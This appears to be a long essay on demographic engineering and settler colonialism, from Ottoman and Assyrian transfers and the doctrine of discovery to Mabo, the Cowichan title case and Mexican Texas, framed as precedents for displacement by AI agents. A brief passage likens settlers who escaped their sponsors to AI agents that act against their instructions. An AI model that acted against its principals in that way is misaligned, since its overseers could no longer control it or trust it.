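# Demographic engineering and settlement as precedents for displacement by created AI agents

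## What demographic engineering is and how numbers become power

Demographic engineering is deliberate policy to change the relative size or weight of the population groups in a place, to change who holds power there. Governments have settled loyal families on a frontier, expelled minorities, paid one group to have more children, redrawn borders to exclude a rival group, and rewritten the rules on who counts as a citizen. Companies, churches and nationalist movements without a state have also done some of these things. Scholars of ethnic conflict popularized the term in the late 1990s, though they do not all define it the same way. The practice is far older. Şeker, in *Forced Population Movements in the Ottoman Empire and the Early Turkish Republic*, cites a count of at least 157 forced transfers by Assyrian rulers between the eleventh and seventh centuries BC, which moved about 4.5 million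 people.

### Three definitions and their borders

The political scientist John McGarry gave the narrowest definition in 1998: "the state-directed movement of ethnic groups as a technique of conflict regulation." Şeker points out that the states McGarry describes use incentives and pressures as well as force, so the definition covers tax holidays for settlers as well as deportations. The Ottoman government used both force and incentives after it conquered Cyprus. A decree of 24 September 1572 ordered one family in ten from four mainland provinces to move to the island and exempted them from tax for two years after they arrived.

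The economist Milica Bookman does not limit demographic engineering to states. In *Demographic engineering and the struggle for power*, she argues that most ethnic groups in multinational states take part to some degree in a "demographic struggle for power". She identifies six methods: population measurement, encouragement of births, assimilation, boundary changes, economic pressure and population transfer. She regards measurement as the least intrusive, since a census office can alter the official size of a group just by changing a definition. Groups that don't run the census can also use measurement to their advantage. Albanians in Kosovo and Macedonia boycotted censuses in the 1990s, which left them free to claim more people than the count would have shown.

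In *Demographic Engineering*, the demographer Paul Morland divides the methods into "hard" and "soft" forms. The hard form changes the size of groups through births, deaths and movement. The soft form leaves people where they are and changes borders or the categories that decide who belongs to which group. The notes to a talk on the book, listed on Podcast Addict under the same title, give Sri Lanka's expatriation of Tamils of Indian origin as a hard case, and the partition of Ireland and Israel's withdrawal from Gaza as soft ones. The distinction doesn't depend on violence. A cash bonus for a third child counts as hard, and the partition of Ireland counts as soft even though it took place during a guerrilla war.

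All these definitions exclude migration that merely happens. Myron Weiner and Michael Teitelbaum, quoted by Şeker, require that the state induced the movement on purpose, which rules out movement that follows wages, that a government allows by neglecting a famine, or that a new dam causes. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because governments that settle a frontier usually give some other reason for it, such as crowded cities or idle farmland, and sometimes they mean it. The United Nations investigators Al-Khasawneh and Hatano (1993), in *The human rights dimensions of population transfer, including the implantation of settlers*, instead refer to transfers that have the "effect or purpose" of altering a territory's composition. An effect test covers policies that governments disguise, but it also covers a badly planned dam, so a history of deliberate engineering still needs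 evidence of intent.

Demographic engineering often follows conquest but is distinct from it, because an army can change who governs a country without changing its population. Al-Khasawneh and Hatano treat military seizure as generally the preliminary step, after which the new ruler secures the land by bringing in a more compliant population, which may take years.

Ethnic cleansing is at the violent end of demographic engineering. A UN Commission of Experts, quoted in the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Defining the Four Crimes* (2019), described it as making an area ethnically homogeneous "by using force or intimidation" to remove people of particular groups. It is not an independent crime under international law, although courts can prosecute the acts that make it up. A government may use administrative and murderous methods together. The Committee of Union and Progress,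 the nationalist party that ruled the Ottoman Empire during the First World War, settled Muslim refugees so that no non-Turkish group would form a majority in a region or exceed 5 to 10 per cent of its people. In the same years it deported and killed Armenians en masse, which most historians call genocide, a description Turkey rejects.

### What "without direct violence" means

Displacement without direct violence means that incumbents, the people who live in a place and hold rights there before newcomers arrive, lose land, majority or political control through steps that the governing law permits. The term describes only those steps, not how the law came to govern. In most of the cases that follow, an army had already taken the territory, or police stood ready to evict a family that ignored a court's ruling on title. A sale under those conditions is nonviolent, but the seller knows that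 force backs the contract.

Al-Khasawneh and Hatano list the ordinary instruments: subsidies, planning, public information, the recruitment of settlers, legislation, and "even the administration of justice". They also describe "low-intensity transfers", which affect a population bit by bit. Four years later, in *Human rights and population transfer*, the final report of the same UN inquiry, Al-Khasawneh reported an expert seminar's view that a transfer can be "gradual, incremental or phased" and still be unlawful. The seminar's test was the free and informed consent of both the people who move and the people already living in the receiving area. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe put the same test into a draft resolution. Much of the history of settlement fails that test, since hardly anyone asked the existing residents. But the seminar produced only a draft declaration,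 and no treaty has followed. A step can therefore be lawful under the law of whoever governs the territory and unlawful under the rules that these experts wanted states to adopt.

### Four channels from numbers to control

Under majority rule, numbers become power most directly through votes. Bookman argues that a larger group wins more seats, and with them more influence over policy and better access to the civil service, the army and the police. A group below a certain size may not be recognised as a group at all. How much power numbers bring depends on the rules, however. Non-nationals make up about 70 per cent of Kuwait's population but have no share in government, because the ruling family controls who becomes a citizen. Elites in power can also write the rules to protect their position before their numbers decline. Bookman cites Abdo Baaklini, who listed an electoral process designed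 so that a group's "preeminence might last irrespective of their size" as one of the methods available to elites in Lebanon.

Newcomers can acquire land long before they become a majority, because a few buyers with capital or a favourable court are enough. Al-Khasawneh and Hatano describe how people who hold land by custom lose it. The government recognises only registered ownership, so it treats unregistered land as its own to give away. Settlement and development then push up land prices nearby. Families who have lost their land buy replacement plots on credit, and many lose those to creditors within a few years. They end up working for wages, often for the newcomers, with less to live on if they refuse the terms.

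A group's labour and tax revenue give it power because others depend on them. Bookman argues that a group which dominates a region tends to control its raw materials and industrial sites, and to steer jobs and school places to its own members. The rest of this paragraph is a short inference. A government that draws most of its revenue from newcomers has reason to please them. A sponsor is the state, company or group that brings in or supports a new population for its own ends. If it can hire newcomers, it no longer needs the incumbents' work, and a strike or boycott by the incumbents loses its force.

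Finally, people who live in a place give their government a claim to it. According to Al-Khasawneh and Hatano, an occupying power moves in its own civilians and then argues that it must stay to protect them. If a referendum later decides the territory's status, the settlers vote in it alongside the earlier residents. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 tries to prevent this by forbidding an occupier to transfer parts of its own civilian population into the land it occupies.

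Lawyers have long disagreed over whether that ban covers settlers who move by choice. Herbert Hansell, legal adviser to the US State Department, wrote to Congress in 1978 that it does, and that a government takes part in a transfer when it picks the sites, supplies the land or finances the building. Al-Khasawneh (1994), in the follow-up UN report of the same title, reprints his letter, which concerned Israeli settlements in territory captured in 1967. Israel argued that the Convention did not apply there because the states it had ousted never held valid title and it had taken the land in self-defence. Defenders of the settlements also read the ban as covering only transfers that push local people out. Some later US administrations dropped Hansell's view, and others returned to it.

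### How long it takes to reach parity

Suppose a territory has 100,000 incumbents, and a sponsor brings in 5,000 settlers every year. Not counting new arrivals, both groups grow by 1 per cent a year. After t years there are 100,000 × 1.01^t incumbents and 5,000 × (1.01^t − 1) / 0.01 settlers, including descendants. The groups are equal when 1.01^t = 1.25, which happens after about 22 years, with about 125,000 people on each side.

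The time to parity depends heavily on the rate of arrival. At 10,000 settlers a year, parity comes in under 11 years; at 2,000 a year it takes 70. At 1,000 a year it never comes, because the incumbents also add 1,000 people in the first year, and the settlers' share of the population approaches half without reaching it. To reach parity, a sponsor has to bring in settlers faster than the incumbent population is growing at the start.

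A minority can also reach parity without migration. If a minority of 40 per cent grows 3 per cent a year and the majority grows 1 per cent, the ratio between them starts at two to three and rises by just under 2 per cent a year (1.03/1.01), so the groups are equal in size after about 21 years. The political effect comes later, because a group that grows through births is young and reaches half the population some years before it reaches half the voters. Birth rates also tend to converge, which would delay parity itself, since the calculation assumes that the gap stays open for two decades.

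| Year | Settlers' share, with 5,000 arrivals a year | Minority's share, with faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 42.4% |
| 10 | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| 15 | 40.9% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 47.4% | 49.7% |
| 25 | 52.4% | 52.1% |

The faster-growing minority gains about half a percentage point a year, and the majority has no reason to act in any one year that it did not have the year before. But the consequences come all at once. In a straight majority vote, a group with 49 per cent loses just as a group with 40 per cent does, but at this rate the larger group wins within a couple of years.

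There is some evidence that people respond to the speed of change. *Politicized Places* (Hopkins, 2010) found that Americans are most likely to react politically against immigrants when their community undergoes a sudden influx while prominent national rhetoric presents immigrants as a threat. Hopkins studied ordinary immigration in one country, so the finding bears on engineered settlement only by analogy. It also complicates the settler case, because the newcomers' share of the population rises fastest at the start, reaching nearly a twentieth after one year and a fifth after five. A sponsor who hopes to avoid causing alarm has to go slower, and at 2,000 settlers a year that means waiting most of a lifetime. Sponsors who moved faster needed some other protection against early resistance, usually control of the territory's government.

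The longer the incumbents wait, the fewer remedies they have. If they halt all arrivals in year 10, the two groups grow at the same rate from then on and the settlers' share stays at 32 per cent indefinitely. If they wait until year 20, it stays at 47 per cent. If the settlers vote in proportion to their numbers, the incumbents also gradually lose the power to order a halt. Before the end of the eleventh year, half-way to parity, they lose the two-thirds majority that many constitutions require for an amendment. Reversing the change after that requires expelling people, partitioning the territory or taking votes away from some residents, all of which are also demographic engineering.

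People have begun to ask the same question about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and act in the world, often as one of many copies. Human populations usually take decades to reach parity because ships, land and the length of a generation limit their growth. Copying a program takes minutes, and only hardware and money limit the number of copies. Agents cannot vote or hold title to land, but they already do work that people used to do.

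## Settler colonies and the legal doctrines that treated inhabited land as unowned, 1493 to the present

Settlers need land before they can become a majority, and European governments claimed the right to grant it long before they controlled it. They did so most completely in North America, Australia and New Zealand, where newcomers stayed and took the incumbents' place. Historians call this settler colonialism, to distinguish it from colonialism that relied mainly on the incumbents' labour. Lawyers defended taking the land with two main arguments. The first, the doctrine of discovery, gave the first European power to reach a territory title to it, or at least the sole right to buy it. The second, which later writers named *terra nullius* ("land belonging to no one"), treated inhabited land as unowned.

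### What the discoverer gained and what the incumbents kept

The doctrine of discovery began as a way to stop Christian kings from fighting over the same coasts. In 1455 Pope Nicholas V issued the bull (formal papal decree) *Romanus Pontifex*. It gave Portugal overlordship of its past and future conquests beyond Cape Bojador in north-west Africa, according to EGO's *The Bull Romanus Pontifex (1455)*. It also repeated an earlier permission to "invade, search out, capture, vanquish, and subdue" non-Christians, in the translation in LDHI's *African Laborers for a New Empire*. African states were too strong for Portugal to use most of this permission, and for a long time it mainly traded from coastal forts. A further bull of 1456 extended the right of conquest to Asia, according to Modrow and Smith's *Inter Caetera*.

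Castile wanted the same protection after Columbus returned. In May 1493 Pope Alexander VI issued another bull called *Inter caetera*. It granted Castile the lands west and south of a line drawn 100 leagues beyond the Azores and Cape Verde islands, unless a Christian ruler already held them. Lands held by non-Christian rulers were included in the grant. Portugal objected to the line, and the two kingdoms moved it by treaty the next year.

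Some churchmen disagreed. In 1537 Paul III declared in *Sublimis Deus*, reprinted by Religion & Slavery, that the Indians should "freely and legitimately" enjoy their liberty and property. A year later, under pressure from the Spanish king, he withdrew the penalties attached to it. The theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued in 1539 that the Indians were true owners, so Spain gained no more title by finding them than they would have gained by finding Spain.

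England never accepted that a pope could divide the world, but it used the same test. Henry VII's 1496 commission to the Cabots covered countries unknown to Christians, whoever lived there. In 1823 the United States Supreme Court turned this practice into a rule of property law in *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*, usually called *Johnson v. M'Intosh*. The Court had to choose between two chains of title. One began with purchases from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations in 1773 and 1775. The other began with a sale by the federal government in 1818, according to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*. Chief Justice Marshall wrote for a unanimous court that only the second was valid.

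Marshall began with the rule that discovery gave a European government title against all other European governments, which it could complete by taking possession. The discoverer alone could therefore acquire the soil from the people living on it. Those people remained its rightful occupants, with a legal claim to stay and to use it as they chose, but they lost part of their sovereignty and the power to sell to anyone but the discoverer. The discoverer could even grant the land to a settler while the occupants still lived there. The settler then held title subject to the Indian right of occupancy, which Marshall compared to a lease for a term of years. The government could end that right "either by purchase or by conquest".

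The ban on private sales followed from this, because if the Crown, and later the United States, held the absolute title, the tribes had no absolute title to sell. Marshall added two narrower reasons. A person who bought from a tribe held the land under the tribe's laws, and the tribes had since ceded the whole area to the United States without reserving the buyers' share. Also, a royal proclamation of 1763 had already forbidden British subjects to buy land west of the rivers that flow to the Atlantic.

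The ban on private purchases gave tribes some protection, since private buyers often cheated them, and the 1763 proclamation cited such frauds as its reason. It also lowered the price tribes received. If a nation would accept $1,000 for a tract that settlers would pay $50,000 for, competing buyers would push the price towards $50,000, while a single permitted buyer would need to offer little more than $1,000. An editor's note to one online copy of the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Johnson & Graham's Lessee v. McIntosh* credits economists with this point. The legal scholar Eric Kades has argued that the rule helped the government take land at the lowest total cost, including both the purchase price and the cost of war.

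Marshall called the claim to turn the discovery of an inhabited country into conquest an extravagant "pretension", but held that it had become law because so many property titles depended on it. "Conquest gives a title which the courts of the conqueror cannot deny," he wrote. He also described the Indians as "fierce savages" and said it was impossible to govern them as a separate people. No tribe was a party to the case. Kades and the historian Lindsay Robertson later showed that land speculators had arranged it with a friendly defendant, and Kades's maps suggest that the two sides' parcels did not overlap.

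Nine years later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, Marshall narrowed the doctrine. He now said that discovery settled which Europeans could buy the land but could not by itself remove the rights of people already in possession. The 1823 version still remained in use, and in 1955 the Supreme Court relied on it to hold that the government could take, without compensation, land that an Indian tribe held only by occupancy, unless Congress had recognised the tribe's ownership.

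### Why Australia had no treaties

British officials usually bought land in North America, however unfair the price, but they did not do so in Australia. In 1768 the Admiralty told James Cook to take possession of useful places "with the Consent of the Natives", or to claim the country for Britain if he found it uninhabited. Cook found people there and in 1770 claimed the east coast anyway. Joseph Banks, the naturalist on his voyage, later told a House of Commons committee that the inhabitants were few and that Britain had nothing they would accept in exchange for their land. The convict fleet landed in 1788 with no instructions to negotiate for land.

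The clearest statement of British policy in Australia came when a settler tried to buy Aboriginal land. In June 1835 John Batman, acting for a group of investors from Tasmania, met Kulin elders near what is now Melbourne. He offered blankets, knives, tomahawks and flour, with a yearly payment to follow, and claimed that they had sold him about 600,000 acres. Many historians think the elders understood the meeting as a ceremony giving strangers temporary access to their country. In August Governor Richard Bourke proclaimed that all such bargains were void against the Crown and that anyone who relied on them was trespassing on Crown land.

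Like *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, Bourke's proclamation denied legal recognition to a private purchase of land. But the American rule left the tribes with a right to the land that the government could end only by purchase or conquest. Bourke's proclamation left the Kulin with no right they could sell, and he did not then offer to buy the land. The trespassers stayed, and within about a year the government had opened the district to settlement. The founding document of South Australia, issued in 1836, reserved the rights of Aboriginal people to land they actually occupied, but colonists there sold the land anyway.

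Courts eventually justified treating inhabited land as unowned by relying on a distinction in English law. In colonies that Britain conquered or acquired by treaty, local law continued until the Crown changed it. In colonies that Britain settled, English law arrived with the first colonists because there was supposedly no law to displace. In *Cooper v Stuart* (1889) the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for the colonies, placed New South Wales in the second group. Lord Watson described the colony as having been, in 1788, "practically unoccupied, without settled inhabitants or settled law". The case concerned whether the government could take back ten acres of an old land grant from a landowner for public use. No Aboriginal person took part, and nobody gave evidence about Aboriginal law. Yet the remark guided Australian judges for a century. In 1971 a judge in the Northern Territory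 found that the Yolngu people had an elaborate system of law governing their land, but ruled that he could not enforce any claim under it.

### When "terra nullius" became the name

The Australian historian Henry Reynolds popularized *terra nullius* as the name for this policy in the 1980s. Critics then pointed out that officials in 1788 and 1835 had never used the phrase. Michael Connor went furthest, arguing in *The Invention of Terra Nullius* (2005) that historians had made the doctrine up.

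The historian Andrew Fitzmaurice found that international lawyers began using the phrase *terra nullius* and its close variants in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, in arguments over Africa and then over polar lands such as Spitsbergen. The phrase grew out of an older Roman law idea that an unowned thing belongs to the first person who takes it. European writers had often used that idea against colonisation, arguing that newcomers could not claim land that its inhabitants already owned.

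In *Why Terra Nullius?* (2005), the legal historian Stuart Banner accepted that the term *terra nullius* came later but argued that Britain treated Australia as unowned from the start. The British believed that only people who farmed had property in land, and they thought that Aboriginal people did not farm. Aboriginal groups were also less able than the Māori or the Iroquois to resist by force when Britain refused to recognize their ownership. Within a few decades many colonists knew that Aboriginal groups owned particular territories, but by then every colonial land title depended on the assumption that they did not.

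Fitzmaurice and Banner are compatible on the main point. Britain did not proclaim a doctrine by the name of *terra nullius* in 1788, but the colony bought no land and paid no compensation, which is what Reynolds's readers mostly cared about.

### Replacement or exploitation

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe gave the best-known general account of why settler colonies treated the existing inhabitants as they did. He argued that a colony that lives off local labour has a reason to keep its workers alive and in place, whereas settlers want the land itself and do better without the people already on it. He called the resulting tendency a "logic of elimination". *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) applies the idea to massacre, and also to child removal, boarding schools, intermarriage policy and the division of shared land into private plots. Wolfe argued that all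 of these reduced the number of people who could claim the land as a people.

As evidence, Wolfe contrasted American racial rules for Black and Native people. Under slavery, a child of mixed descent born to an enslaved mother was a slave, which added to the owner's wealth, and later laws counted people with any African ancestry as Black. Rules for Native Americans often had the opposite effect, because descendants who married outsiders could cease to count as Indian and lose their claim to land. Wolfe also wrote that "invasion is a structure not an event", meaning that later laws about land and membership continue the taking after the fighting ends.

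New Zealand is a good test because Britain recognised Māori ownership there. In the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, Māori chiefs accepted some form of British authority, though the English and Māori texts differ on how much. The Crown guaranteed their lands and reserved the sole right to buy them. The figures for 1840 are estimates, and those for 1858 and 1896 come from government counts, which may have missed some Māori. The last column shows what the Māori share would have been if their number had stayed at 80,000.

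| Year | Māori | Europeans | Māori share | Share with no Māori decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | about 80,000 | about 2,000 | 98% | 98% |
| 1858 | about 56,000 | about 59,000 | 49% | 57% |
| 1896 | about 42,000 | about 701,000 | 6% | 10% |

Māori lost their majority in New Zealand in 18 years. Their falling population brought that date forward, but even if their numbers had held steady, they would have made up only a tenth of the population by 1896. Most of the added settlers came during the gold rushes of the 1860s or on government-paid passages in the 1870s. Much Māori land also passed to settlers in this period, partly through a land court that turned shared ownership into titles that could be sold.

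The figures support Wolfe's claim that settlers replaced the existing inhabitants, but they give weaker support to his claim that settler colonialism is a lasting structure that eliminates them. The Māori population began to recover around 1896, and in the 2023 census about 890,000 people, nearly 18 per cent of the country, identified as Māori. Māori have not regained most of their land. Wolfe's defenders treat this as proof that the structure persists, while a sceptic can reply that land is seldom returned after any kind of conquest.

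British India was the other kind of colony. The 1901 census counted about 294 million people in the Indian empire, fewer than 200,000 of them European. Until 1833 the East India Company, which governed for Britain, restricted European settlement because it wanted tax from Indian cultivators and feared that unruly settlers would provoke revolt. Britain took a great deal of wealth out of India, and famines under its rule killed millions, but Indian cultivators still worked most of the land. When Britain gave up power in 1947, its officials and soldiers could go home, but there was no comparable point at which New Zealand's settlers would leave.

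### Colonies that kept the incumbents as workers

Many colonies fall between New Zealand and India. France began conquering Algeria in 1830 and settled Europeans on much of its best farmland, but Algerians worked the settlers' farms and always far outnumbered them. By 1954 there were about a million Europeans and over eight million Muslims. The Europeans kept power through unequal voting rules and the French army, and most of them fled within months when Algeria became independent in 1962.

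South Africa mixed the two systems more thoroughly, as settlers took Africans' land and also depended on their labour. Whites made up about a fifth of the population in 1911. In 1913 the Natives Land Act restricted African landownership to reserves covering about 7 per cent of the country, a share that Parliament later raised to about 13. The reserves could not support the people assigned to them, so men went to work in mines and on farms owned by whites, and pass laws controlled where they could live.

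Robin D. G. Kelley, an American historian, objected to Wolfe in 2017 mainly on the ground that settlers in southern Africa wanted "the land and the labor, but not the people". Wolfe had accepted that settlers often needed Indigenous workers, but held that replacement remained the dominant aim. That defence makes his theory hard to test, because hardly any colony could then count against it. Comparing the sizes of settler and Indigenous populations is more useful here. Where settlers became a large majority, they still govern, but in Algeria and South Africa they remained a minority and lost exclusive control within a few generations.

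Historians of Indigenous peoples also object that an account in which elimination is always under way can leave out what Indigenous people did to prevent it. Pekka Hämäläinen's work on the Comanche, for example, describes a nation that dominated the southern plains for over a century and restricted where Spanish and Mexican colonists could live. In *Settling for Less* (2023), Lachlan McNamee argues that states often fail to find enough willing settlers, especially once people can earn more in cities. If he is right, replacement depends on wages and migration as well as on a settler state's intentions.

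The political use of the concept is also disputed. The American critic Adam Kirsch argued in *On Settler Colonialism* (2024) that activists use it to make whole countries permanently illegitimate, since a founding crime could be undone only by removing the settlers' descendants. The dispute is sharpest over Israel. Wolfe and others apply the term to Zionist settlement because of its land purchases and the loss of Palestinian homes. Opponents reply that Jews had an ancient connection to the land, that many came as refugees and that no mother country sent them. Most scholars who use the term say that it describes a relationship and does not call for anyone's expulsion. Kirsch objects to how people use the idea, so his argument does not affect the population figures, which anyone can accept without adopting Wolfe's theory.

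### How much came from disease, killing and law

In 2019 a team of geographers led by Alexander Koch estimated that the Americas had about 60 million people in 1492 and had lost around 90 per cent of them by 1600, chiefly to epidemics. Both numbers are uncertain because no one counted the population in 1492. Infection also did more harm among people whom colonists had enslaved, starved or driven from their land, so some of the deaths had more than one cause.

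Killing usually accounted for a smaller part of the decline in Indigenous populations, but not everywhere, and how much smaller is not known. Benjamin Madley's study of California found that the Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870. He counted between 9,492 and 16,094 killings of Native people by non-Indians from 1846 to 1873, or roughly 8 to 13 per cent of the fall. In New Zealand, the wars of 1845 to 1872 killed perhaps 2,000 Māori, about a twentieth of the decline between 1840 and 1896. Earlier wars between Māori groups armed with European muskets had killed many more.

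In Australia, violence may account for anywhere from 3 per cent to about a third of the fall in the Indigenous population between 1788 and 1900. Estimates of the population in 1788 run from 300,000 to 750,000 or more, and roughly 100,000 people remained in 1900. Reynolds first put frontier killings at about 20,000, while Raymond Evans and Robert Ørsted-Jensen later estimated over 65,000 in Queensland alone. The lower percentage combines the lowest estimate of killings with the highest starting population, and the higher percentage does the reverse. Both are rough, since a fall in population also reflects births that never happened.

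Epidemics emptied many districts but did not transfer title, and survivors still had claims to the rest. In the United States the government obtained most of the land through treaties, about 370 of which the Senate ratified between 1778 and 1871, though many followed a war or the threat of one. In Australia the law treated the whole continent as the Crown's without any sale. So although disease caused most of the deaths, most transfers of ownership happened through law. Settlers and soldiers used force to put that law into effect, so the loss of land cannot be divided neatly among disease, law and force.

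### Mabo and the Vatican

On 3 June 1992, in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*, Australia's High Court abandoned the assumption that inhabited land was unowned. It held by six to one that the Meriam people's ownership of their land in the Murray Islands, in the Torres Strait, had survived annexation. Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people had sued Queensland ten years earlier, and they could show gardens with boundaries that families had inherited for generations.

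The majority in *Mabo* distinguished sovereignty from ownership of land, which earlier judges had treated as one. Britain gained sovereignty, and with it "radical title", the ultimate power to grant land or keep it for public use. This did not make it the owner of land that people already held under their own laws. Their rights, which the court called native title, continued until the government did something inconsistent with them, such as granting the land as a private freehold. The judges also said that no Australian court could question British sovereignty itself. Marshall had accepted the same limit in 1823. *Mabo* in effect gave Aboriginal people something close to the right of occupancy that he had left to the tribes.

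The ruling had important limits. Freehold owners lost nothing, and a narrower majority of the court held that no compensation was due under common law for native title that governments had already extinguished. Claimants must also show an unbroken connection to the land under their traditional laws. The Yorta Yorta people, who lived in the heavily settled Murray valley, lost their claim in 2002 because courts found that this connection had lapsed. Native title now covers more than two fifths of Australia, but mostly in remote areas and often as a right shared with others, and the peoples whom settlers displaced first are the least likely to benefit.

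On 30 March 2023, two Vatican departments said that the Church "repudiates" the concepts behind the doctrine of discovery. They added that the fifteenth-century bulls had never expressed the Catholic faith and that colonial powers had manipulated them for political ends. Indigenous campaigners had asked the Church to revoke the bulls formally, but the statement did not do so and pointed instead to *Sublimis Deus*. It changed no property law. American titles depend on the decision of Marshall's court, and Marshall had noted that Spain did not rest its claims on the Pope's grant alone.

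### The Cowichan ruling and its appeals

In Canada, disputes over Aboriginal title now extend to private land. Courts there have accepted since 1973 that such title could survive British rule, and the 1982 constitution protects it. The Supreme Court first declared Aboriginal title over a specific area in 2014, in a case that excluded private land.

The Cowichan, whose main communities are on Vancouver Island, claimed the site of Tl'uqtinus, a village on the Fraser River in what is now the city of Richmond. Colonial policy had excluded Indigenous land of this kind from sale, according to *The Historic Cowichan Decision* (2025) by OKT Law, a firm that represents First Nations. The Crown granted it to private owners anyway between 1871 and 1914, according to the law firm BLG (2025). After a 513-day trial, the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's trial court, ruled for the Cowichan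 on 7 August 2025. They won about 40 per cent of the 1,846 acres they had claimed, or roughly 740 acres, according to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025).

In *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada (Attorney General)*, the trial judge found in 2025 that the Crown grants "unjustifiably infringe" Cowichan title (declarations reprinted in Young 2026). She declared most of the federal government's titles on that land, and the city's, "defective and invalid" because the Crown had no statutory authority to make the original grants. The Cowichan had not asked her to cancel private owners' titles, and she did not, but she ordered the province to negotiate in good faith over how those titles and Aboriginal title can exist together.

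Private owners still have reason to worry about what that negotiation would change. Montrose, the largest landowner in the area, said it had spent over $300 million on warehouses there and owed about $200 million in mortgages on them. It asked to reopen the trial, arguing that nobody had given it formal notice. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that Young refused in June 2026 and called the request an abuse of process, since Montrose knew about the claim and had waited until after the judgment. In 2017, the court had declined to make the Cowichan notify private owners.

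Every party has appealed. The federal government is defending the validity of the grants it inherited from the Crown, and the Cowichan want the rest of the land they claimed. In Musqueam Indian Band's *Appeals Divisive Decision on Aboriginal Title and Fishing Rights* (2025), the Musqueam, a First Nation from the Vancouver area, say that Richmond and the south arm of the Fraser are their own traditional territory, so they object to a court awarding title and fishing rights there to nations from Vancouver Island.

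The central legal question is whether two parties can hold title to the same land. Marshall held in 1823 that they cannot both have absolute title. Young held that private ownership and Aboriginal title can coexist, though neither owner may be able to make full use of the land. Three months later, in a case brought by the Wolastoqey Nation, the New Brunswick Court of Appeal ruled that courts cannot declare Aboriginal title over privately owned land, because such title includes a right to exclusive use. It left open a finding that could support compensation from the Crown. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal from that ruling, without giving reasons. BLG's *Recent developments in Aboriginal Title litigation* (2026) therefore treats the law as unsettled and each decision as authoritative mainly in its own province.

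The Nuchatlaht, a First Nation on the west coast of Vancouver Island, avoided this problem by claiming only Crown land that no other First Nation contested. Their trial took 54 days. In April 2026 the British Columbia Court of Appeal granted them title to all 201 square kilometres they had claimed on Nootka Island, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in October to hear an appeal, according to The Canadian Press. The Cowichan case is further behind. The court had not yet entered its final order when Young ruled on Montrose's request in June 2026, and BLG expected that the provincial Court of Appeal could hear the case in 2027.

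## Settlers who escaped the control of their sponsors: Texas, Rhodesia and others

A government that fills a territory with settlers has to trust them to hold it on the government's behalf. This mostly worked for Britain in Australia and New Zealand, because Britain and its colonists broadly agreed about who should end up with the land. It failed where settlers had other loyalties or wanted more than their sponsor would allow. Mexico invited American colonists into Texas in the 1820s, tried in 1830 to stop more from coming, and lost the province in a war six years later.

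### Why sponsors give control away

Economists call this a principal–agent problem: a principal relies on an agent who has different aims and whom it cannot closely monitor. AI researchers use the same term for AI agents that act against their instructions. The political scientist Sean Gailmard, in *Agents of Empire* (2024), applies the idea to the English crown and its American colonies. The crown knew little about what a colony could produce or how its politics worked, yet it granted charters that gave private founders long-term control in return for only a small share of the proceeds. In the chapter *Economic Incentives*, Gailmard explains these terms as an inducement to people risking their money on a distant colony, who wanted assurance that the crown would not take it over once it became profitable.

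The terms that attract settlers to a frontier also make them hard to govern later. Tax exemptions leave the government without local revenue to pay for officials or troops, and self-governing towns give the settlers leaders and a militia. The government can threaten to cancel their grants while they are few, but it has to send an army once they are most of the population.

### What Mexico offered

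When Mexico became independent in 1821, it had only a few small towns in Texas, chiefly Béxar (now San Antonio), Goliad and Nacogdoches. Comanche, Karankawa and other Native peoples held most of the rest. Spain's garrisons had protected little beyond their own surroundings. In January 1821 Spanish officials approved a plan by Moses Austin, an American businessman, to bring in 300 families. He died that year, and his son Stephen F. Austin carried out the plan under Mexican rule. In an appeal that Wallace McKeehan reprints in *Bustamante's Decree of 1830*, Stephen Austin later argued that only a settled population could hold the frontier, and that the colonists had never cost the government a cent. The low cost made the policy attractive, but it also meant that Mexico had hardly any soldiers or officials among the colonists.

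Sons of DeWitt Colony Texas' *Colonization Law Decree of 1823* collects the laws that set the terms of colonization. The national law of 1824 left land grants to the states but required federal approval for any colony within 20 leagues (about 50 miles) of a foreign border or ten leagues of the coast. Congress also promised not to ban foreign colonists before 1840, unless "imperious circumstances" required it against people of a particular nation.

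The state of Coahuila and Texas added its own law in 1825. It used contractors called empresarios, who had six years to bring in at least 100 families and received about 23,000 acres for every 100 families. A family that farmed and raised cattle could claim about 4,400 acres for some $30, payable in instalments from the fourth year. That was less than a cent an acre before surveyors' and officials' fees, while the United States charged at least $1.25 an acre in cash.

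Colonists had to swear to obey the federal and state constitutions and to observe the Catholic religion, and they lost any land they had not occupied or cultivated within six years. In return, they became naturalised Mexicans when they received land and settled on it. They paid no ordinary state taxes for ten years, and Congress had exempted them from import duties for seven. Any 40 families could found a town and elect its officers.

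Austin chose his colonists, distributed their land and commanded their militia, and for some years he served Mexico well. In December 1826 Haden Edwards, another empresario, proclaimed an independent republic at Nacogdoches after the government had cancelled his contract. Austin's militia marched with Mexican troops against the rebels, who fled. Austin's settlers had good reason to defend the Mexican government because they held their land titles from it.

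### Terms that officials did not enforce

The religious condition meant little in practice. Austin reminded his settlers that Catholicism was the religion of the nation and tried to find them a priest, but none lived in the colony until 1831. State law required newcomers to prove only their "Christianity", which a Protestant could truthfully swear to. The historian Carlos Castañeda, in *Our Catholic Heritage, Volume VI*, credits that word to the Baron de Bastrop, an ally of Austin who sat in the legislature for Texas.

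Slavery mattered more, because many of the colonists came from the southern United States to grow cotton. The state constitution of 1827 declared that no one would be born a slave and banned the import of enslaved people after six months. The legislature then agreed to recognise labour contracts signed abroad. Before crossing the border, slaveholders had the people they enslaved sign contracts that bound them to work off a debt their nominal wages could never repay.

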